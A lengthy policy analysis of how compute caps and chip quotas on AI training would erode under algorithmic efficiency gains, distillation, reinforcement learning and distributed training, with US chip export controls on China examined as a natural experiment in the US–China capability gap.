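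Followers can catch up faster because they learn from the leader. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, or use the stronger model to write training data. Even without access to the model, a follower knows that the result is possible. In their 2025 estimate, Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled. Scher included them, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones unless something prevents it.

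The lifetime formula should use the catch-up rate because it estimates when a capped developer will match models that already exist. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using those models, so capped developers could keep learning from them, which makes the higher estimates more relevant. But Scher's sixtyfold figure relies on a few erratic levels, and his overall guess is 20-fold. If efficiency improves 10- to 20-fold a year, a 10^24 cap would hold new models below the 2025 frontier for roughly two to three years, or a little less if the frontier needed only 10^26.

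Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability, but as Ho points out, it does not let a developer reach a higher one with the same compute. Once capped models had caught up with the old ones, there would be no stronger models to copy, so the catch-up rate would no longer apply. Ho and colleagues' 2025 figures imply that better methods alone would then raise the frontier by about 0.3 points a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with 0.55 in recent years. On the central estimate, a fixed cap would therefore pause frontier progress for a few years and then roughly halve its pace.

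When two rivals are competing, the follower gains the most ground during the pause, because the leader's best models stop improving while the follower can still learn from them. The follower's progress slows only as it catches up.

### Keeping the cap's force

To keep a cap equally restrictive, governments would have to divide it each year by the annual gain in training efficiency. They would have to halve it every seven or eight months if efficiency tripled each year, and every three months if it rose sixteenfold. With a tenfold annual gain, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall within two years to 10^22, the level at which MIRI's proposal would begin monitoring.

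The monitoring rules would have to tighten along with the cap. A limit of 16 chips on unmonitored clusters would need to fall to a single chip after two and a half years if efficiency triples each year, or after one year if it grows sixteenfold. Scher and Thiergart conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that inspectors must either monitor a growing amount of compute or start with a large amount. Barnett writes that if research continues unchecked, one consumer graphics card will eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and control through compute will no longer be feasible.

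If Washington or Beijing vetoed a lower cap under MIRI's draft, the cap would stay the same while efficiency gains let developers do more within it. A schedule of automatic cuts would avoid this, but the drafters would have to guess how fast efficiency would improve. If they planned for a threefold annual gain and the actual gain was sixteenfold, the cap would still loosen in effect by more than fivefold each year.

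Thresholds that only trigger scrutiny need to rise over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from about 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. A regulator with limited staff would want to raise such a threshold, but a government trying to hold back the same capabilities would want to lower its cap, so a single legal limit cannot serve both purposes for long.

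### Faster chips

Hardware improvements affect compute caps and chip quotas differently. A training cap of 10^24 FLOP allows the same amount of computation on any chip. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 50% utilisation would reach the cap in 23 days, and chips twice as fast would take half as long, but neither could lawfully go further. Faster chips do make an illegal run quicker and easier to hide.

A chip quota that counts processors, rather than computing power in H100-equivalents, allows more computing power with each new generation of chips. If chips doubled in speed every two years, a state with a quota of 100,000 processors could quadruple its computing power in four years by replacing its old stock. On the 2025 scale this is worth 0.168 × ln 4, or about 0.23 points, compared with about 1.2 points from better methods over the same period. Counting processors would therefore weaken the quota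 less than better methods would, but it would favour whichever state could make or buy the newest chips.

A quota that kept newer chips from a state would raise its training costs, but might not delay it for long enough to matter. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, projected that by 2027 a developer confined to older chips could pay roughly ten times as much for training. It would still reach frontier capabilities only two to three years after the leaders, provided that new methods remained widely available. The projection used the slower rates of efficiency improvement known in 2024, and faster improvement would shorten the delay.

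### Limits on research

MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient methods, and Barnett argues that some such limit would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. By the table's figures, a cap of 10^24 would last longer than that without such a limit, more than a year even at the fastest rate. Barnett's estimate fits a cap nearer the frontier, since one set at a fifth of the frontier's compute would last about seven months if efficiency improved sixteenfold a year.

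His argument is part of a wider analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He lists fifteen pathways in four groups: failures to track and monitor chips, erosion of training thresholds, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles. He also judges whether governments could undo each one. He thinks they could reverse a refusal to accept inspections or a lack of deterrence, but would find it difficult to locate chips that have already scattered. He classes continued efficiency gains as "almost impossible" to reverse, along with new paradigms and the creation or release of dangerous models.

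The classification is a judgement, based on the fact that nobody can withdraw a method once others know it. The pathways also reinforce one another. For example, better methods make each untracked chip more useful and can lead directly to a dangerous model. Barnett sees no clear marker of the point of no return, so he wants governments to preserve their options early. He proposes tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and opening channels between Washington and Beijing, none of which would halt development now.

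A limit on research would be harder to write and to check than a limit on chips. Barnett would limit only work that raises general capability, but he leaves the exact scope open. Ho thinks much of the measured progress reflects better training data, which developers filter, generate with other models or buy from specialist firms. If so, the boundary is harder to draw, because a ban on new training algorithms would miss those gains and a ban on improving data would restrict ordinary commercial work.

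Checking compliance would mean tracking researchers, as in MIRI's draft, and Barnett warns that they could move to states that refuse to cooperate. Secret government programmes are a worse problem. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of classified laboratories too, and even a state with no secret programme would struggle to prove that it had none. On the other hand, few people can advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if a government quietly recruited them. That advantage disappears if AI systems can do the research themselves, because tracking people would then miss it.

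### Whether past rates would survive a cap

Every estimate above comes from years in which compute grew while methods improved. Ho and colleagues (2024) warned that this makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Their trend implies that better methods alone cut the compute needed 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they found no direct example of a reduction that large in their data.

Part of the measured gain may depend on growing compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), trained language models with old and new designs at several small scales. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor for the same performance at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives modern methods an advantage of more than 20,000 times. On this account, a few inventions produced most of the gain,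 which kept growing because developers kept training larger models. At 2023 levels of compute, the move to the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and data.

Of a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 amounts to about 9% a year. If only that part continued under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, capped models would need about 70 years to match the 2025 frontier.

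That is almost certainly too long. It assumes that nobody would find another invention like the transformer, and it rests on experiments that leave out post-training and stop at 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale of interest. In an earlier study of how much compute new methods need, Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. Researchers who could no longer train larger models would also have a strong reason to look for models that need less compute.

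Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote although training compute grew little, and he attributes this mainly to better data. This is some evidence that progress can continue under a cap on training runs. It is weaker evidence that the same is true under a chip quota, because laboratories were also spending large amounts of compute on experiments to find better training recipes, and a quota would restrict those too.

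## Experiments on doing more with less compute

Developers use compute to find better training methods as well as to apply them, so a limit on compute could slow the efficiency gains that would otherwise let them train more capable models within that limit. The size of this effect depends on how much compute the research needs.

### What it costs to find a new method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines 36 methods used in pretraining, the main phase of training, for two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight graphics processors, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

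About half of the methods could have been developed under a limit on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a hardware limit of eight H100s. His limit on operations covers everything a researcher computes in a given period, so it is stricter than a cap on single runs. By his figures, MIRI's draft agreement would have stopped almost none of this work. For 24 of the 36 methods, all the experiments together used less than 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no supervision. The most expensive method, which trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once, used about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, below the draft's ban at 10^24. The draft therefore needs its separate restrictions on research.

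Nine of the methods used almost no operations, but some of these needed many chips. They include ways of dividing one model among many processors. One team tested its design on hardware equal to about 480 H100s. A limit on operations would not have affected that work. A chip quota would have stopped it only if the quota was smaller than that, and any quota a major power might accept would allow many thousands of chips.

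Excluding the nine methods that used almost no operations, the compute used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware capacity used roughly doubled each year. If those trends continued, developing a typical method in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks limits at those levels might slow progress.

Barnett counts only the experiments that researchers published, which leaves out failed attempts, many later tests at larger scale, and the closed laboratories' own inventions. The hardware result is weaker than the result for operations, because he has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 methods and lacks them for ten of the twelve that used more than 10^22 FLOP. If those ten needed large clusters, a hardware limit would have blocked more than half of the methods. On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason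 to use less.

### Why small tests can mislead

Barnett's count gives every method equal weight, although a few methods produced most of the gains. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separate methods that help at every scale from those that help mainly in large models. From published results, they estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 20 to 50, and that mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a large model for each piece of text, cut it by a factor of 7 to 11. Both help mainly in large models. The methods that help at every scale each cut compute by less than a factor of two.

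Sanderson and colleagues then tested five methods on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. In the table, a gain of 2 means a method matched the unmodified model with half the compute, and a gain below 1 means it needed more compute than the unmodified model.

| Method | Expected to help | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
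| Layer normalisation | At every scale | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | At every scale | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | At every scale | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three combined | At every scale | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Mainly at large scale | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Mainly at large scale | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two methods expected to need scale improved as the model grew, but neither beat the unmodified model. The combined gain from the methods expected to help at any scale fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, which fits the classification poorly. The team also stopped every run after 50,000 steps, though the full-size model needs about 600,000 to finish learning, so some of the measured gain may be a faster start that would shrink later. These results show that developers can improve small models with little compute, but they provide little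 evidence about which improvements would still work in frontier models.

Small tests can also exaggerate how well methods work together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that multiplying the separate gains from the methods tested predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement from combining them was 7.9-fold.

Small experiments can mislead developers about how to train larger models. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to put most of it into larger models rather than more data. Later researchers traced this mistake partly to the small size of the experiments. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow together, and by Barnett's count their experiments took about 10^23 FLOP. The two methods perform almost equally at the scale where Kaplan's team worked, but the gap widens at larger scales. Gundlach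 and colleagues estimate that switching to Hoffmann's method saved a factor of 3.7 in compute at 2023 levels.

A cap on single runs would make such errors harder to find, but they would also matter less, since nobody could legally train at the scale where the better recipe works better. Researchers would select methods that work below the cap. Some of the methods they missed would become available when the cap ended, which would add to the overhang.

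### Whether researchers can replace chips

A laboratory with too few chips could hire more people, who might design better experiments and so need fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They assembled 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how the firms changed their mix of chips and staff as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. Their first model is

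ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Above 1, firms can readily make up for a shortage of chips with people. At 0 they need both in fixed proportions, and extra people without extra chips achieve nothing.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers, at 2.58. At that value, if chips and researchers start out contributing equally, a laboratory could lose half its research compute and keep its pace by hiring about 60% more researchers.

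They then considered the possibility that useful experiments must be close in size to the frontier model, so that each one takes more compute as models grow. When they measured research compute by how many such experiments it could run, σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that estimate, no amount of hiring makes up for running fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which model is right, and the data are not enough to decide. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio the press reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, since a different way of pricing compute lowered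 it to 0.89, just inside the range where chips and researchers cannot easily replace each other.

If near-frontier experiments matter most, a cap on single runs could make research easier. The compute needed for a full-scale test stops growing once the largest legal model does, while the developer's chip stock continues to expand. The cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in the opening example could complete about 430 runs of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. A quota that froze the number of chips would remove that advantage.

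AI systems that can do research would act as additional researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats experimental compute as an input that could still limit progress. Under a quota, running these systems would also leave fewer chips for experiments.

### How much compute the final run takes

R&D compute is all the computing power a developer spends on building models, including experiments, generated training data and models it never releases. The common claim that final training runs take about a tenth of this compute comes from Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024. OpenAI's investor documents, as reported by journalists, listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that the $1 billion was half of the real research cost, which brought the total to $5 billion.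 It estimated that the final runs for the models OpenAI released around that time cost about $500 million.

The largest of these models was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that its run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures together give a cost of about $130 million and the high ones $1.2 billion, so this run alone could account for 3% to 24% of the R&D total. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how rough the one-tenth estimate is. The investor documents also date from September 2024 and include projections for the rest of that year.

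Final training runs also take a minority of R&D compute spending at much smaller companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the accounts that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, although OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and without that model it would be about 12%. Because these are shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs probably account for a higher share of the operations performed.

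MiniMax and Z.ai trail the frontier and could copy much of what the leaders have learned, but Epoch AI concludes from their spending that followers still have to pay for experiments. A chip quota would therefore restrict research by followers as well as leaders, whereas a cap on the final training run would leave most of both groups' spending unaffected.

A developer under a quota could give up experiments to free compute for a larger final run. If final runs take a tenth of R&D compute, this could make them at most ten times larger, equivalent to about eight months of recent frontier progress. The developer could do this only once, and would lose the experiments that produce the next round of methods.

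Running the same chips for longer would gain less. Epoch AI reports that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but thinks runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense. Extending a 100-day run to nine months would multiply its compute by 2.7, which is worth less than four months of progress.

A government could also take chips from other users. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI. If the same were true within one state, its government could double frontier developers' supply without a larger quota, provided it was willing to deprive everyone else. By the same relation, doubling the compute of the largest run would gain about two and a half months.

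### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have put much of their extra compute into the stages after pretraining. They train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. A reasoning model can improve through more of this training before release, or through more computation on each question afterwards. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that more computation on each question explains most of the recent improvement.

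OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. A developer could also cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, though Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate from limited data. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training.

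Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the techniques it used for GPT-5 to a model of GPT-4.5's size because rivals were gaining on it, and a larger model would have needed more time and experiments and caused more training problems. A cap set between the two models' training compute would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, which is better at coding and search. But OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, since its projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

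Developers may not be able to repeat the saving. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and any further increase would noticeably raise the total for the training run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

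Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives another reason to expect the gains to slow. Using OpenAI's published benchmark results, he finds that a model typically needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more compute when answering. The first increases in reinforcement learning compute were practical because developers started from almost none, but he thinks further ones will soon be impractical, leaving longer reasoning as the main source of progress.

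Epoch AI replied that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since the models Ord studied. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model tasks that it previously couldn't do however long it reasoned. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, likewise attribute major recent gains to more reinforcement learning.

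This disagreement matters for choosing between a training cap and a chip quota. A well-drafted training cap could count reinforcement learning, which happens before release, but no training cap would limit the computation a model does for its users. A chip quota would, because a model that uses 100 times more compute per question can answer only a hundredth as many questions on the same chips. A government that cared most about a few valuable tasks, such as weapons design or AI research, might accept answering fewer questions.

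### What a capped "run" would have to include

Existing legal thresholds are based on the assumption that pretraining accounts for nearly all of the compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the "cumulative compute" used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks this wording would have to be stretched quite far to cover reasoning models.

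A cap that covered the way GPT-5 was trained would need to count the compute used in every stage that changes the model's weights. This includes the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model. The cap would also need to count the compute used to train any earlier model that the developer started from. Otherwise, a developer could build a large model in stages that each stay under the cap. MIRI's draft addresses this separately by capping further training of each older model at 10^23 FLOP.

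Training data generated by other models is harder to handle. Epoch AI asks whether, when a large model generates data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger. If so, any model that learned from one of today's frontier systems would start far above a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and regulators would have to decide how to treat ordinary web text that AI systems wrote. If not, developers could use distillation to pass on much of what an older model can do while using little of the compute the cap allows.

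Even the broadest definition of a training run would leave out experiments and the computation done for users. To cover experiments, governments would have to cap all R&D compute, as some proposals would. They could cover both only by limiting chips or their use.

### Training across distant sites

Chips that train one large model normally exchange results continuously, so developers put them in one place with very fast connections. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their results only occasionally. Barnett names one such method, DiLoCo, and the techniques behind the INTELLECT-1 model as work that could seriously challenge limits on large training runs. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests that further advances might make it possible to train dangerous models across small sites.

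Spreading a training run across sites usually wastes some compute, but capability grows with the logarithm of compute, so even a large loss is tolerable. A developer that lost half its compute to poor coordination between sites would end up with a model only about two and a half months behind. Governments therefore shouldn't rely on inefficiency to make this kind of training unattractive. The more important uncertainty is whether the methods will keep working as models grow.

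Distributed training would not weaken a cap that treated cooperating sites as a single run, as MIRI's draft does, or a quota that counted every chip, because distance does not change the number of operations in a run or chips in a state. It would weaken rules that apply only to sites above a certain size. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lowering the size at which monitoring begins, which would make the regime more intrusive. Under a quota, distributed training would also let a state combine many medium-sized data centres for one large run, where previously its largest site set the limit.

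### Which substitutions each limit would stop

| Way of economising | Under a cap on single runs | Under a chip quota |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for better methods in small experiments | Continues, with a growing chip stock | Continues, with a fixed chip stock |
| Moving compute from experiments to the final run | Stops at the cap | Up to ten times more compute, once |
| Training for longer | Stops at the cap | About 2.7 times more compute |
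| Replacing pretraining with reinforcement learning | Allows stronger models under the cap | Saves chips, but uses some for experiments |
| Reasoning for longer on each question | Unrestricted | Possible for fewer questions |
| Combining distant sites | No gain if they count as one run | Uses existing chips together, but adds none |

A chip quota is harder to get around than a training compute cap because most substitutes for training compute still use chips. Under a quota, a developer could move compute to the final run, train for longer and take chips from other users, but together these would give it perhaps a year of extra progress at recent rates, and none could be repeated. Better methods and reinforcement learning weaken both limits because they reduce the compute needed for a given result.

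The experiments provide the weakest evidence on how quickly better methods would arrive under a compute cap or chip quota. Sanderson and colleagues' larger model had 110 million weights, and the most compute-intensive method in Barnett's catalogue used less than a thousandth of the compute of the biggest run of 2025. Results at that scale cannot show which methods would fail in a much larger model or which would help only there. The researchers also chose to work at small scale, and many could expect a company to test the promising ideas on a large cluster later. Under a binding limit, nobody could run that later test, and developers would have to decide which small-scale results to trust.

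## US chip controls on China as a natural experiment

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nobody designed the controls as an experiment, but they limited only one of the two competitors, so researchers can compare them. This is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a whole industry runs short of chips, which small experiments cannot show.

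The comparison has no clear baseline because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rules, and most of the money either country has put into large language models came later. Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese developers would have been if they could have bought every chip they wanted.

### Four years of changing rules

American pressure on Chinese chipmaking began before the chip rules. Since 2019 the US and Dutch governments have stopped ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines to China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

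The October 2022 rules barred exports to China of chips that combined high computing speed with fast data exchange between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly and could be sold legally until the US tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was poor at training models but good at running them, an ability that became more valuable once reasoning models arrived. In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence to export the H20, but it relented that summer.

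In December 2024 the United States also banned sales of high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2026 it approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, up to a limited volume. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again, mainly to restrict the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary by Lennart Heim, calls the early measures "too little, too late" because officials took months to act on warnings. This meant that the strength of the controls kept changing, and Chinese firms could usually anticipate the next change.

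### Where China's chips came from

Chinese firms bought chips and memory before US controls took effect. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the AI company DeepSeek, reportedly acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the first rules. Firms also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before the 2024 ban, and Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, obtained processors that TSMC had made for an intermediary. These purchases still mattered a lot in 2026, when only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei made used Chinese-made memory. 80,000 Hours reports that the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

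Other firms bought chips that fell just below the legal limits. In 2026, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards to use for AI. A chip quota that counted only chips above a certain speed would encourage firms to do the same.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. One smuggling network that 80,000 Hours describes moved, or tried to move, chips worth at least $160 million, or about 5,000 at an assumed $30,000 each. A large criminal case may therefore account for only a small part of the trade. Enforcement can still reduce smuggling. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers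 from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

Renting is the biggest channel. Until the rules changed in November 2026, a Chinese company could lease chips abroad that it could not legally buy. Tencent made a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They had rented about 300 servers there. If each server held eight H100s running at 50% utilisation, the cluster could have matched the estimated training compute of DeepSeek's R1, 4 × 10^24 FLOP, in less than six weeks.

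China's domestic production is much smaller than these imports and rentals. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a 2026 report for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. They add that even China's limited output depends on American and allied machinery.

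Huawei's chips are also slower. Its forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second in a low-precision format, compared with 5 × 10^16 for Nvidia's Rubin R200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The Ascend has half the Rubin's memory and about a fifth of its memory speed. China could make up for slower chips by using more of them, but the shortages of memory and advanced machinery also limit how many it can make.

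Because of these channels, the American advantage in chips that developers can use is far smaller than the advantage in production. Fist and colleagues put it at about tenfold. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, five years after the controls began.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many test scores into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

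More recent estimates tend to be smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reports. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of tasks that models can complete and put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but Epoch AI also estimates a four-month gap for 2026.

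The American lead looks smaller in rankings based on which chatbot's answers people prefer. Stanford University's AI Index found the best American model ahead by only 2.7% on one such ranking, which the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* presents as evidence that the American lead has almost vanished. But users may not notice differences in ability on the hardest tasks, and those differences matter most for a race.

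Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. Moonshot claimed it was comparable to the best American models. According to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, the US and UK governments jointly assessed it and concluded that it was probably closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities.

A gap in months also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 defines the backward-looking gap as the time since an American model first reached the follower's present level, and the forward-looking gap as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower covers that distance as fast as the leader did. Epoch AI's four-month gap between open and closed models corresponds to 8 points on its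 index. At the frontier's average pace since September 2024, 14 points a year, gaining those points would take nearly seven months.

Measuring the gap by public release dates probably makes China look closer to the United States than it is. American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while there is evidence that Chinese laboratories release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, as a personal estimate. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" because the Americans have many unreleased models.

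### What a sixteenfold advantage should buy

Epoch AI observes an American lead of about seven months, which looks small given the difference in computing power. IFP tried to explain why in an estimate that ChinaTalk describes. It found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Using the historical relation between compute and capability, IFP calculated that this ratio should give a lead of about 13 months. Experiments of the kind DeepSeek ran with R1 suggest that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months of that through distillation, which means training on the outputs of stronger models. This leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the observed gap.

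If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the conversion takes the form

lead = m × log₂ R

where R is the ratio between the two sides' compute and m is the number of months that each doubling is worth. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so IFP's 13 months implies that m is 3.25. Recovering half of the lead is then worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

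IFP's value for m is higher than the one implied by Ho and colleagues' capability scale, on which a doubling is worth about 2.5 months. The difference may be reasonable, because the 2.5-month figure covers only the training run, while a developer with more chips can also run more experiments. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project assumed a ratio of five when it predicted an American lead of three to six months. Fist and colleagues, writing for the institute that produced the sixteenfold figure, used ten. These figures differ partly because some compare countries and others compare leading laboratories.

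The table shows how much of the lead copying would have to explain, if the observed gap is seven months.

| American compute advantage | Lead from compute, 3.25 months per doubling | Left for copying to explain | Lead from compute, 2.54 months per doubling | Left for copying to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 0.5 | 5.9 months | none |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 3.8 | 8.4 months | 1.4 |
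| 16 times | 13.0 months | 6.0 | 10.2 months | 3.2 |

Copying could therefore explain six months of lost lead or none. This estimate is the difference between two uncertain numbers, so modest errors in either have a large effect on it. If the true gap is nine months, as it would be with ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased models, every figure in the two copying columns falls by two months. ChinaTalk puts the combined effect of all forms of copying at more than 6.5 months, which would be hard to reconcile with a compute lead of only 13 months.

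IFP calibrates its estimate of distillation separately from this subtraction, but the evidence behind the calibration is thin. In one test, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. DeepSeek could see its own model's full reasoning and was teaching a much weaker student. A company that copies Claude has neither advantage, because Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning and the company's own model is already strong.

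Other estimates are not fully independent. Saif Khan, a co-author of IFP's August report, said in the Hindustan Times article that the gap could almost double without distillation. The August report put the lead at about eight months and said that stopping distillation might add another seven, citing "a US industry estimate". Together these would total about 15 months from a tenfold compute advantage, while the later calculation gives 13 months from a sixteenfold advantage.

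### How much copying matters

Distillation has become more useful as American developers have shifted toward reinforcement learning and related techniques. These now use more than half of the developers' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times article. A trailing developer that trains on a stronger model's successful answers avoids most of the trial and error that makes this stage compute-intensive.

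Chinese firms have collected answers from US models on a large scale for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property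 theft, but they made no firm commitments.

A count of messages does not measure how useful they were. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the likely effect of the campaigns that Anthropic described in February "very mixed", and notes that nobody knows how much use went undetected. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. Fudan University's centre for AI governance points out that Anthropic's announcement both accused Chinese rivals and defended American chip controls.

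Chinese laboratories also distil American models for reasons other than a shortage of chips. Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that independent laboratories do it mainly because they lack good data, while those inside large technology groups can use data from the rest of the business. On this view, a company like Moonshot would still distil American models if it had plenty of chips.

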